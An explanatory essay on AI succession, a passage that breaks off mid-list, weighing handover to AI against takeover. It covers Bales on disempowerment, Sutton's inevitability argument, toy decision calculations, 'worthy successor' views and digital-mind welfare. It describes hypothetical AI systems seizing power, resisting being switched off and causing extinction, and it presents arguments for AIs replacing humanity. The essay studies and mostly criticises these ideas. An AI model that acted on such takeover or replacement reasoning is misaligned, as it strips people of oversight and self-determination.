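# Human interests and the transition to an AI-dominated future

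## What would a transition to an AI-dominated future be, and which human interests are at stake?

An AI-dominated future is one in which AI systems, not humans, make most of the decisions that shape civilisation, whether or not any humans are left. People disagree about how likely that is and whether it would be bad. Successionists welcome the prospect of AI replacing humanity as the leading form of intelligent life. In November 2026, leaders of rival AI companies clashed over whether people should accept a "handover" of society to AI, as Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*.

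Such a future could come about in very different ways. Two questions sort them: do humans survive, and who decides that the transition happens?

| | Humans decide | AI systems decide, or nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Humans survive | Handover, after which AI systems keep people well | AI systems seize power and keep people alive |
| Survival depends on who counts as human | People gradually turn into digital minds, each by choice | People gradually turn into digital minds because competition leaves them little choice |
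| Humans die out | People stop having children and AI carries on | Violent takeover |

Violent takeover is the scenario that worries people inside the AI industry. ABC11's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports their warnings that AI could escape human control and threaten humanity's survival. The philosopher Émile Torres doubts the arguments for expecting such a takeover, but *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) describes one version, in which an artificial superintelligence attacks with lethal drones or synthetic pathogens while undermining finance, farming and government. The paper also describes a much gentler extinction, in which the superintelligence persuades everyone that having children is wrong and the species dies out over 120 years. Whether that belongs under "humans decide" depends on how the superintelligence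 persuaded them. People chose if the arguments were good and nobody was coerced, but it is hard to say they did if the superintelligence has a superhuman talent for manipulation.

A handover is a deliberate transfer of decision-making from humans to AI. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve futures from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. Life after a handover might resemble the "benevolent dictator" scenario, in which everybody knows that an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people approve. The scenario doesn't specify how the AI gained power, so the same society could also arise without a handover. In the grimmer "zookeeper" scenario, an all-powerful AI keeps some humans around, who lament their fate.

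The middle row needs explaining. A digital mind is a computer-based system that has, or might have, experiences or interests of its own. One way to create one would be to upload a person, which means running the processes that used to run in the person's brain on a computer. Suppose that people do this one at a time until no biological humans remain. Whether humanity has died out then depends on how it is defined. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher of existential risk, defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, and by that definition it survives. Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, defines it as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, and concludes that it has ended, even if the machines can do everything that people could. The other question also becomes unclear, because if the uploads are still the same people, perhaps humans never handed anything over.

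### What it would mean to lose power

Disempowerment is humanity's loss of the power to shape its own future. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes three ways humanity could be disempowered.

Domination is being under someone's illegitimate power. Legitimate power over people need not disempower them. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who sets the training and picks the positions with the team's consent and for the team's good. He stays mostly neutral about what makes power illegitimate, though he thinks it plausibly matters whether the holder could use it against the interests of the people under it. Incapacitation is losing the ability to build a decent day-to-day life: to get food and shelter, form relationships, and do something meaningful. Disenfranchisement is humans as a species losing their influence over the decisions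 that shape civilisation, whether they used to exercise that influence through a democracy or through one dictator's whims.

Bales wrote about AI systems seizing power, but his distinctions apply equally to a handover. An AI-dominated future involves a large degree of disenfranchisement by definition. It need not involve incapacitation, and people under the benevolent dictator might live better than anyone does now. Whether it involves domination is harder to settle. Consent counts against calling it domination, as it does for the coach. But some philosophers think that being able to control others illegitimately is domination even if nobody uses that ability, and an AI that could do what it liked with people would have it however kind it was. Bales notes that AI systems might avoid this by building institutions that limit what any of them can do to humans.

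Bales also describes a case where it is unclear whether humans have lost anything they should mind losing. Humanity keeps most of Earth's resources and runs a flourishing society there, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. Humans have no say in most of what happens in the galaxy. He leaves somewhat open whether this is disempowerment. Once humans and AIs shared a civilisation, it might be just for the AIs to have more influence, if they had moral status and outnumbered humans. But that wouldn't mean people should see this as desirable beforehand, while they can still decide whether to create such AIs. This point about timing applies to every transition in the grid.

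Bales shows that AI systems could gain power without humans losing it, because "power" can mean either power over others or the power to get things done. One party can have power over others only if someone else is dominated, but many people can gain the power to get things done at once. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do much more than before, and the patients may also be able to do more. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that resources such as money and technology help with almost any goal. That is a reason to expect them to seek the power to get things done, and concluding that humans would be disempowered as a result requires further premises.

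Bales considers two reasons AI systems might want power over humans: to use their labour, and to stop them from switching the systems off or building rivals. For this to happen, the systems would have to be capable enough to control people, but not so capable that human work is worthless to them and human resistance harmless. He calls this range a Goldilocks zone. The argument is also much simpler if force gets better results than trade, but it often doesn't, because even the winner of a war suffers losses.

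The other possibility is that AI systems take the resources that people need. This risk depends on how far the systems' goals reach, not on whether humans are useful or dangerous, so it doesn't require a Goldilocks zone. A program whose goal is to give advice on one stock trade within the next minute has little use for the world's farmland, but one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, by any means and without end, could use nearly everything.

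All this assumes that AI systems will gain a great deal of power and will not care about human flourishing. Even on those assumptions, Bales judged in 2024 that the arguments for radical disempowerment were speculative and the matter unsettled. Since then, Mills reports, breakthroughs in mathematics and reasoning have convinced industry insiders that superintelligence is imminent. These breakthroughs strengthen Bales's premise that AI will be far more capable than people at the relevant tasks, but they give much less support to his premises about open-ended goals and about force working better than trade.

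Humans can also lose power without AI gaining any. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. If AI systems disrupted the food supply badly enough, people would lose control over whether they eat, even though no machine had taken charge of anything. Economies, cultures and states could also gradually stop responding to human preferences without an AI takeover.

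### Which interests, and how much they count

"Human interests" can mean at least four things in these debates:

1. the welfare of the people now alive;
2. their say over their own lives and institutions;
3. the survival of humanity;
4. the realisation of human values by whoever comes later, human or not.

A transition can serve some of these interests and badly damage others. Tegmark's "protector god" is an AI that maximises human happiness, intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of control, and hides so well that many doubt it exists. People's welfare could hardly be better, but whenever the AI chooses to intervene, they only feel that they have a say. If self-government matters for more than how it feels, they have lost a good deal and may never find out. The "zookeeper" AI secures human survival and little else. In the "descendants" future, AIs replace humans but give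 them a graceful exit, and people see the AIs as parents see a gifted child. People alive at the time may do well, and human values may or may not carry on, but humanity in the ordinary sense ends.

Survival and welfare can conflict even without AI. Finneron-Burns gives the example of climate change. If it threatens extinction, people may have to give up a lot of what they enjoy so that humanity lasts longer. She is not sure how much of that sacrifice is worth it, and nothing about AI makes the question easier.

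Survival is also easy to confuse with the survival of values. Toby Ord, another philosopher of existential risk, counts as "humanity" any new moral agents that humans give rise to. In his sense, humanity could survive as an AI civilisation that responds to moral reasons, even though someone who means the species could see that civilisation as humanity's end. Torres warns that two people can therefore agree that human extinction must not happen while one works towards a future the other finds repugnant. Human values can also conflict with having a say. The surest way to realise today's values later might be lock-in, which means fixing them so that later generations cannot change them, but those generations would then have less say than people have now.

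People can also disagree about how much weight human interests should have. Someone might value them only as a means, for example because contented humans are less likely to obstruct something more valuable. Someone else might give them the same weight as any other being's interests. This is the impartial position, and *Elements and Types of Utilitarianism* lists impartiality as one of the four elements that all utilitarian theories share. Giving each being equal weight doesn't guarantee humans an equal share of the outcome, though, if other beings far outnumber them.

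Human interests might instead get extra weight. Finneron-Burns, drawing on Bernard Williams, argues that it can matter to humans that humans do science and make art, even if it doesn't matter from the point of view of the cosmos whether humans or robots do. Critics use the term "speciesism" for giving a being's interests more or less weight because of its species, and they consider it a prejudice.

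The strongest weight an interest can have is a veto, which means that no gain elsewhere can make up for its loss. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the language of a veto when he replied to reports that he favoured surrendering human agency. He wrote that people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination" to make society safer or more efficient (quoted in Castro 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Taken literally, this gives a veto only to the second item in the list. This position is consistent, since a person can give human welfare exactly the weight of anyone else's welfare and still hold that nobody may take away people's say over their institutions.

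### How the main ethical views differ

The remaining terms are easier to explain with a small example. Ten people are alive and have three options. The numbers measure lifetime well-being, with zero for a life that is neither good nor bad for the individual living it. The individuals who come later exist only in the option where they appear.

| | The ten living people | Those who come later | Sum |
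|---|---|---|---|
| Keep control | 8 each | 20 humans at 8 each | 240 |
| Last generation | 10 each | AI systems that feel nothing | 100 |
| Replacement | 6 each | 200 digital minds at 5 each | 1,060 |

Welfarism is the view that only the well-being of moral patients, beings whose interests count morally for their own sake, makes an outcome better or worse. Bramble writes in *Welfarism* that the value of a possible world depends entirely on "how individuals are faring". So a welfarist looks at the numbers in the table and ignores the word "humans" and who is in charge. Whether people have a say matters only if it changes how well somebody's life goes. But welfarism alone does not settle which option is best, because welfarists disagree about how to use the numbers.

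The total view ranks outcomes by total well-being, which *Population Ethics*, an introductory article, defines as the number of individuals times their average well-being. By that measure, 100 people at 10 are as good as 200 people at 5, and it makes no difference whether extra well-being goes to someone who already exists or to someone new. Replacement is therefore much better on this view, and it would still be better if the ten living people sank to minus 10 each, since the total would then be 900.

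On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Jan Narveson's slogan is that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. None of the later individuals exists in more than one option, so their happiness is no reason to choose the option that contains them. Only the ten count, and Last generation is best for them and Replacement worst, which reverses the total view's ranking. Many people find this hard to accept. Bramble imagines a generation that unanimously decides to be the last, although any descendants would have had good lives. The decision seems very bad, but it is hard to name anyone for whom it is bad.

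Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a leading moral priority. In the example, longtermists focus on the middle column of numbers because the choice makes a difference of at most 40 units to the living and of 1,000 to those who come later. The total view therefore leads naturally to longtermism, but a longtermist need not accept the total view. Someone who thinks that a good future must contain humans, or at least carry on human values, cares just as much about that column and may still reject Replacement.

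Human-centred ethics covers views that give humans, humanity or human ways of life a value that an impartial sum of well-being leaves out. Someone with such a view will probably lean towards Keep control, the only option in which humanity goes on. If they multiply human well-being by some number *k*, but not that of digital minds, Keep control is worth 240*k* and Replacement is worth 60*k* + 1,000. Keep control then comes out ahead only if *k* is greater than about 5.6, so even counting humans fivefold is not enough. With 2,000 digital minds instead of 200, *k* would have to be greater than about 56. For any fixed multiplier, Replacement comes out ahead once there are enough digital minds. A veto would rule out Replacement however many there were, which appeals to people who want that result but also makes the veto hard to defend when the good on the other side is very large.

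The value of 5 for each of the 200 digital minds in the table is an assumption. If they felt nothing and had no interests, Replacement would be worth 60, and on the total view it would fall from the best option to the worst.

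## Does rationality require an orderly handover to AI?

Some successionists argue, without relying on any of these ethical views, that AI will take over whatever people do and that a reasonable person will therefore help it happen smoothly. The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early version of this argument in *Mind Children* (1988). He argued that societies compete much as organisms do, so a country that gave up automation would soon lose out to its rivals. If the whole species agreed to give up technological progress, it would still die out eventually, from a virus, an asteroid or the swelling of the sun. Moravec thought of the machines that would displace people as humanity's children. People would live off the machines' work for a time and then fade away, as aged parents do.

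Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI systems by trial and error, took up the argument in a talk in Shanghai titled "AI Succession". He advised that "we should embrace it and prepare for it", a position that *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) quotes and condemns. According to Clark's summary of the talk in *Import AI 340* (2023), Sutton expects that humans can arrange a "comfortable retirement" for themselves if they manage the transition carefully.

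In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton gave four reasons for thinking that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people don't agree about how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

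This is a forecast, and turning it into advice takes two more steps:

5. Resistance would make the change violent, or at least much worse.
6. If people can't stop something and resisting makes it worse, reason tells them to prepare for it.

### Do the premises hold?

Patel accepted all four of Sutton's reasons, and few people on either side now doubt steps 2 and 3. Whether states could still agree to hold back is an empirical question, discussed later. But step 1 proves less than Sutton needs, because states can ban a technology without agreeing on how to run the world. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban biological weapons even though they agreed on little else.

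Step 4 is plausible as a comparison between species. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, but their survival depends on what people decide. Among humans, the link between intelligence and power is much looser. Sutton remarked in the same interview that most people have no influence over who controls the atom bombs, and that even citizens don't seem to control their states very much. Presidents and generals presumably owe their control to something other than greater intelligence. Armies, laws and property can keep power with people who are not especially intelligent, sometimes for centuries. Perhaps none of this would hold against an intelligence gap as wide as the one between humans and chimpanzees, but that claim needs a separate argument. AI systems could also become able to do a great deal without ruling anyone, as Bales's distinction between two kinds of power showed.

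Sutton's conclusion is also broader than a handover to AI. He says that succession either to AI or to humans augmented by AI is inevitable. If augmented humans end up in charge, humanity may not have handed anything over.

Sutton says less about step 5. He told Patel that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's own way, since people want different futures and will end up fighting over them. According to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear*, he prefers "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that he has also argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, and that people might in some contexts regard them more as citizens than as tools. One can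 use these views to argue for step 5, on the grounds that people who try to keep a capable being enslaved give it a reason to fight them.

Resistance may well lead to conflict with an AI that already exists and wants to be free. But people can also resist by not building such an AI. Enforcing that decision might lead to conflict between humans, which is a real harm, though a different one from a war with machines. Where AI systems do exist, the threat of conflict is a reason to make a deal with them, which requires much less than letting them run everything. If they would attack only because they feared being switched off, people could promise not to switch them off. A handover also weakens the humans' position, because an AI that already runs the army and the economy has less reason to keep its side of any bargain.

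Sutton's worry about aggression applies to his own proposal too. Many people don't want succession, and a handover would settle the future against their wishes.

### From "it will happen" to "we should welcome it"

Step 6 is sensible as far as it goes, just as it is sensible for people who live on a flood plain to build on stilts. But that doesn't mean they should be glad about the flood, and Sutton wants people to be glad about succession. In the summary of his February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) describes AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe. If so, he thinks, people should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Inevitability can't justify that attitude, because it can make resistance pointless but has no bearing on whether succession is good.

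Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar complaint in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He thinks Sutton and others mistake evolution for progress, assuming that we should welcome whatever evolution tends towards. Evolution has often been bad for humans. Hendrycks adds that restraining it might be good for AIs too, since competition to spread favours selfish AIs over kinder ones.

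Something inevitable can still be far off. Everyone will die, and it is wise to make a will, but it doesn't follow that anyone should arrange to die this year. The swelling of the sun, Moravec's example, is also inevitable but billions of years away. If humans could run their own affairs well for another thousand years before AI replaced them, those years would be worth having, and a deliberate handover now would give them up.

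Sutton has other reasons to be glad. In the interview he said that people have tried to understand intelligence for thousands of years, so success would be a triumph for science and the humanities. He also described four great stages from what he called the point of view of the universe: dust, stars, life, and now designed beings. He argued that until now people could make new minds only by having children, without understanding how the minds worked. He thinks the current situation is "pretty bad", which makes him open to change.

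Patel replied well. He pointed out that the Nazis were human, yet people would still worry about handing power to a generation of Nazis, so regarding AIs as kin doesn't make it safe to give them power. Dissatisfaction with the present also doesn't justify accepting every change. A Russian who was sick of the tsar still had good reason to ask what the Bolsheviks would do. Patel also suggested treating AIs as good parents treat their children, making some effort to give them sound values without planning their lives. Sutton asked whether there were any values that everyone could agree on. Patel thought not, but parents still teach their children to be honest without such agreement.

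Sutton conceded that people can choose whether to see AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by. If that is a choice, someone who chooses horror isn't necessarily reasoning badly. He also agreed that change should be voluntary. If succession is voluntary, people may refuse it, and it is hard to see how they could do so without resisting.

### Can reason choose the goal?

The usual philosophical reply to Sutton and Moravec goes back to David Hume. He held that people can use reason to work out how to get what they want, but not to determine what to want. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". Modern philosophers call this the instrumental view of rationality. If it is right, reason alone can't require a handover. An argument can only show that a handover would serve some goal that people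 already have, such as staying alive or filling the galaxy with intelligence.

Hume also wrote that it is not contrary to reason to accept total ruin to spare a stranger slight discomfort. So successionists, who would happily see humanity replaced for the sake of future machines, aren't irrational either, however much other people may dislike the idea.

Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system could be far better than any human at all three and still have no goal except making paperclips. Many arguments for succession rely on a link between intelligence and running the world well. If the thesis is true, we can infer almost nothing about whether a successor would run the world well from the fact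 that it is more intelligent. But the thesis is only about what is possible, and it leaves open how likely the AI systems people actually train are to have bad goals.

Kantians reject the instrumental view. Immanuel Kant held that the moral law binds every rational being, whatever it is made of, and that each must treat the others as ends and never merely as means. Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian, argues that anyone who acts for reasons has to value their own capacity to do so, and that consistency requires them to value it in others. If she is right, and a superintelligent AI would be rational in this sense, people would have less to fear from it. But they wouldn't have a duty to let it rule them, since a being that respects others as ends would also have to respect their wish to govern themselves. If anything, a Kantian AI would turn down a handover that people had not freely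 agreed to.

The doubtful step in Korsgaard's argument is the one from valuing one's own agency to valuing the agency of others. An AI might value its own agency, understand that humans value theirs, and see no inconsistency in caring only about its own. It might also be excellent at planning but lack what Kantians mean by rationality, because it never steps back to ask what it has reason to do.

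Moral realists think there are facts about what is worth wanting, and that people can discover them. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pain like anyone else, except when it will happen on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. His preference looks irrational, even though he makes no mistake about how to get what he wants. If goals can be irrational, perhaps a very intelligent AI would notice its irrational goals and drop them, as people drop false beliefs.

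Bostrom can grant that Parfit's man is irrational, because his thesis concerns intelligence only in the narrow sense, and such a man could still be brilliant. An AI might also know every moral truth and not care. Some realists reply that nobody can fully understand why agony is bad and remain unmoved by it. That may be true of humans, who know what agony feels like, but it is risky to assume the same about a mind that may never have felt anything.

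Even if the realists are right, they have shown only that reason *could* require a handover. Whether it does depends on what the moral facts are, and people would have to argue about those by ordinary moral reasoning.

### Resisting or handing over: a worked example

Suppose instead that people know what they want and only need to choose the means. They can resist an AI takeover or arrange an orderly handover. If they resist, there is a chance *q* that a disorderly takeover happens anyway, an outcome worth 0. Otherwise humans go on leading civilisation, which is worth 100. Resisting is then worth 100 × (1 − *q*) on average.

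If an orderly handover is worth 60, it beats resisting only if *q* is greater than 40%. If it is worth 10, *q* must be greater than 90%. Two people who agree about the danger can therefore reach opposite conclusions without either reasoning badly. If both put *q* at 50%, the one who values the handover at 60 should hand over, and the one who values it at 10 should resist.

The 0 for a disorderly takeover is also a value judgement. Someone who cares mostly that intelligence flourishes might give it 50, because the machines would carry on either way, while someone who expects horrific suffering might give it −100. If the handover is worth *V* and the takeover is worth *D*, with *D* less than 100, handing over is better when *q* is greater than (100 − *V*) ÷ (100 − *D*). The table shows this threshold.

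| | Takeover worth 50 | Takeover worth 0 | Takeover worth −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handover worth 90 | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Handover worth 60 | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| Handover worth 10 | Never | 90% | 45% |

The middle row is awkward for some successionists, because the less someone minds a disorderly takeover, the weaker their reason to avoid one by handing over early. The case for an orderly succession depends on how much worse a disorderly one would be, and most of that difference is presumably what would happen to humans. The argument for humans giving up control therefore relies heavily on human interests. A successionist who values the AI future at more than 100 avoids this problem, since they would prefer handing over even if resistance were certain to succeed. But their argument then no longer depends on the danger of resisting, only on a claim about the value of the successors.

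The example also overstates the value of the handover by assuming that it will go to plan. Suppose there is a 30% chance that it goes as badly as a disorderly takeover. A handover that would be worth 60 if it worked is then worth 42 on average, and *q* has to be greater than 58%.

A third option is to wait. Suppose the AI systems are equally likely to be good successors, worth 100, or bad ones, worth 20, and nobody can tell which yet. Handing over now is worth 60 on average. If *q* is 50%, resisting for good is worth 50, so handing over now looks better. But if ten years of research would reveal which kind they are, people could wait, then hand over to good successors and resist bad ones, which is worth 75 on average. If waiting carries a chance *r* of a disorderly takeover, it is worth 75 × (1 − *r*), which is better than handing over now if *r* is less than 20%.

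The numbers are invented, and research might not give a clear answer in ten years or ever. But people who wait can usually hand over control later, while those who hand it over now may never be able to take it back. Anyone who argues for acting now should have a reason to think the danger of waiting is high, and a general argument that succession will happen eventually doesn't provide one.

### Would a greater mind deserve to take over?

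Some successionists think that minds greater than ours ought to inherit the future because they are greater, an argument that doesn't rely on danger. Google co-founder Larry Page contended that restraining digital minds would be wrong and that people should let the best minds win, according to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Sutton has asked why an AI that becomes smarter than people shouldn't also become more powerful. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) rejects this view but first describes its appeal, which is that standing in the way of an AI better and more capable than we are might look like the most parochial selfishness.

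"Best" is ambiguous in the phrase "let the best minds win." It could mean the most able to win, which makes the phrase circular, or it could mean the wisest or kindest. Minds like that might lose to something more ruthless, so people who cared about wisdom would have a reason to interfere on their behalf.

Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur, has the most developed proposal. He thinks the aim of building advanced AI should be a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and wise that you would gladly have it, rather than humanity, determine the future path of life. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invite-only symposium on the idea. One guest, the former congressman Brad Carson, protested that AI could remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella told him that he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with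 him. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier also thinks few people hold such views, but he told the *Wall Street Journal* that they "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence", as Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* reports.

Chin and colleagues cite Faggella when they note that some successionists explicitly oppose the torment and destruction of humans, although they add that his position still leaves room for future digital species to replace humanity as we know it. His definition also includes a safeguard that Page's slogan lacks, since a successor is worthy only if you would gladly prefer it. But the definition doesn't specify who "you" refers to. If it means everyone, one person could block any successor, and if it means only the people who attend the symposium, everyone else may get a successor they never wanted. A person who wouldn't gladly prefer any successor also hasn't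 failed to follow an argument, because the definition appeals to preferences without giving a reason to have them.

It is also hard to specify what would make a successor worthy. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander says he would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were conscious, were clearly distinct individuals, and cared about things like art, science and philosophy. Some of these traits would come with almost any goal. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips would study physics, because physics helps to make paperclip machines, but it might have no use for music. As the orthogonality thesis implies, a successor could pass every test of intelligence and still lack most of what Alexander hopes to find in it. Consciousness would be even harder to check for, and if the successor lacked it, humanity would have stepped aside for something that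 experiences nothing.

### Humanity as a boot loader

Elon Musk's comments show how easily people conflate these ideas. In August 2014, he tweeted that he hoped people were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer by loading the operating system, then passes control to it and has nothing further to do. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that by October 2026 he had recast his 2014 warning more optimistically, saying that humanity's success could involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, though he continued to warn about AI's risks.

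One could read this as plain successionism. A boot loader isn't needed once the machine is running, so if being one counts as success, humanity may succeed by becoming unnecessary. Earlier in the year, the blogger Zvi had concluded in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk didn't seem very concerned about whether humans survive, as long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent.

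A milder reading of the original tweet stresses the word "just". People could start something greater than themselves and also carry on, as a teacher does after a brilliant student leaves.

Musk's later interviews partly support the milder reading. On 20 October he told the biographer Walter Isaacson that humans can't expect to stay in control of machines vastly more intelligent than they are. In 虎嗅网's Chinese translation, *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he compares humanity's future position to that of chimpanzees in a nature reserve. His remedy is to build curiosity and a love of truth into AI, so that it finds human civilisation worth preserving. He therefore accepts something close to Sutton's forecast without concluding that humans should bow out. But his remedy seems weak. A curious AI might keep humans to study, but it would not need eight billion of them, and it might learn more by interfering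 with their lives than by leaving them alone.

When Musk was asked directly about the boot loader on 1 December, he said that digital intelligence will exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more, but that he doesn't think humans should give way to it, according to 虎嗅网's translation of a second interview (2026). He wants humans to remain as a safety backstop because nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is, while humans have at least shown that they can cope with conditions on Earth.

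This is a reason to keep humans only while the machines might break down. Musk does seem to want more than that. In the same interview, he recalled telling Page that the future must include humans and not only machine consciousness, at which Page called him a speciesist. The future Musk likes best is still AI-dominated. It is the one in Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, where superintelligent AIs look after humans and help them flourish. Musk objects to humans disappearing, and appears to mind much less about who is in charge.

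### Creating greater minds without being replaced by them

Suppose some AI would be a greater mind than any human, by whatever standard matters. People might then have a reason to create it, and they would have a reason to treat it well once it existed. Neither is a reason to let it replace them. Parents may have a reason to have a gifted child, but they don't have to give up their lives or their property when she is born. Similarly, being cleverer than other people doesn't entitle someone to their votes.

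One might reply that importance should grow with capacity, and that the gap in capacity between humans and AI would be much bigger than any gap between humans. But then the worthy successor would also have to make way as soon as a still greater mind became possible, and so would every successor after it. Someone might accept that, but it would be odd to ask humans to give up everything for a mind that would have to do the same in turn.

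Greater capacity might instead qualify a mind to make decisions, as it qualifies a surgeon to operate, because its decisions would be better. That is an argument for taking its advice, and possibly for more than that. But the argument depends on the mind judging well, and people could give it authority over some things without disappearing.

The argument that humans should go because greater minds are valuable also assumes that there isn't room for both. That would sometimes be true, but not always. Suppose there are 100 units of resources, and each produces 20 units of value when AIs use it and 1 when humans do. Giving everything to the AIs produces 2,000 units of value. Leaving humans one unit of resources produces 1,981, which is less than 1% worse. Most people would accept that loss to avoid ending humanity, even if they were certain that the AIs had greater value. Someone who still wanted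 to give the AIs the last unit would have to believe that each resource must go wherever it produces the most value and that nothing else counts.

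## Would the welfare of AI minds outweigh human welfare?

On the total view, each resource should go wherever it produces the most value, so a lot depends on how much well-being a digital mind could get from the resources that keep a human alive. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that it could be vastly more than the human gets. They call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a "super-beneficiary". Their argument holds even if the same amount of happiness counts equally in digital minds and humans.

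Digital minds could multiply as much in a few years as humans do in centuries, as long as somebody can pay for the hardware. A human takes nine months to make and many years to raise, but a digital mind can be made in the time it takes to copy a file, and the copy starts out as an adult. Each would probably also be cheap to keep, since it would need no food or housing and never fall ill. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, which would be 120 times as much life from the same energy.

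The lives might also be more pleasant. Pleasure and pain evolved because they helped our ancestors reproduce, so pleasures fade and people get bored. A designer could leave those limits out. More speculatively, Shulman and Bostrom suspect that human pleasure has a lower ceiling than human pain. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose every chance of reproducing, but no single meal or mating matters nearly as much, so evolution favored pain that is more intense than pleasure. Engineered minds might feel pleasures as good as the worst pains are bad. If each of the ten minds enjoyed life a little over eight times as much as the human, the same energy would produce 1,000 times the welfare.

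A mind on fast hardware might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, but running twice as fast takes roughly twice the hardware, so it gets no more experience per unit of resources. Speed does let a single individual benefit from more resources. A billionaire's second billion buys little extra happiness, whereas a digital mind could keep buying subjective years at nearly the same price until it approached the limits of the technology. These gains can go to minds that already exist, so even someone with a person-affecting view has to count them.

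Other theories of well-being give similar results. If a good life consists of knowledge, friendship and achievement, digital minds could have more of each. If it consists of getting what one wants, people could build minds that want only for there to be at least fourteen stars. (Many people would see that as a problem with the theory, not as a cheap way to do good.)

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism by describing a "utility monster", which gains so much more from every sacrifice than the victims lose that utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to it. Parfit pointed out that a life millions of times better than the best human life is hard to imagine, but a very large population isn't. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* includes the objection that Shulman and Bostrom don't distinguish these two cases.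 Because digital minds would be easy to copy, many of them could collectively outweigh a human, but it doesn't follow that any one of them could. This distinction makes no difference on the total view, which adds up everyone's welfare. It matters if we compare individuals' claims one at a time, because if no single digital mind needs energy more than a starving person does, the starving person may have the strongest claim regardless of the number of digital minds.

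### What a strict maximiser would leave for humans

Suppose digital minds in the earlier example get 1,000 units of welfare from each of the 100 units of resources, instead of 20, while humans still get 1.

| Share for humans | Human welfare | Digital welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 50% | 50 | 50,000 | 50,050 |
| 1% | 1 | 99,000 | 99,001 |
| Nothing | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

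If a unit of resources produces 1,000 units of welfare in digital minds but only 1 in humans, each unit transferred from humans to digital minds raises total welfare by 999, so a strict maximiser would transfer everything. Shulman and Bostrom accept that this follows from simple utilitarianism once super-beneficiaries exist and humans are no longer useful to them. But reserving 1% of resources for humans would lower the total by just under 1% compared with giving digital minds everything. This would hold even if digital minds were a million times as efficient, because the share of welfare lost can't exceed the share of resources reserved.

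Shulman and Bostrom suggest a much smaller reserve. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. The last option is about 99.99% as good as possible on the total view. They think it may also be more than 90% as good as possible from an ordinary human point of view, because digital minds would make the world so rich that 0.01% of its wealth would be far more than people have now.

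On those figures, both sides should accept the split unless they are very sure of winning. If each side sees the other's favourite outcome as practically worthless, the humans should refuse only if their chance of getting everything is above 90%, and the digital minds' supporters only if theirs is above about 99.99%.

For a strict maximiser, though, the small percentage doesn't justify the reserve. Reserving one unit in the example reduces total welfare by 999 units, almost ten times what humans could produce with all 100. Shulman and Bostrom offer other reasons for the reserve: people might be wrong about morality, they hold different moral views, and a compromise could prevent a fight. They also point out that societies already protect minorities that are expensive to support, including the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family.

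Such a bargain may be harder to keep than to design, since digital minds that outnumber and outthink humans could take the reserve back. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold it. Building minds to agree to one's own privileges is somewhat creepy, and many people would object to parents doing this to their children. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, because there may be no natural default.

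### Shiller's argument for stepping aside

The philosopher Derek Shiller had already argued that humans should not just share the world with such minds but leave it to them. The argument of Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), goes roughly like this:

1. People will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally.
2. They will be able to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and impossible desires, so these minds could have much better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently.
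3. Resources are finite, and the ones that sustain humans could sustain artificial minds instead.
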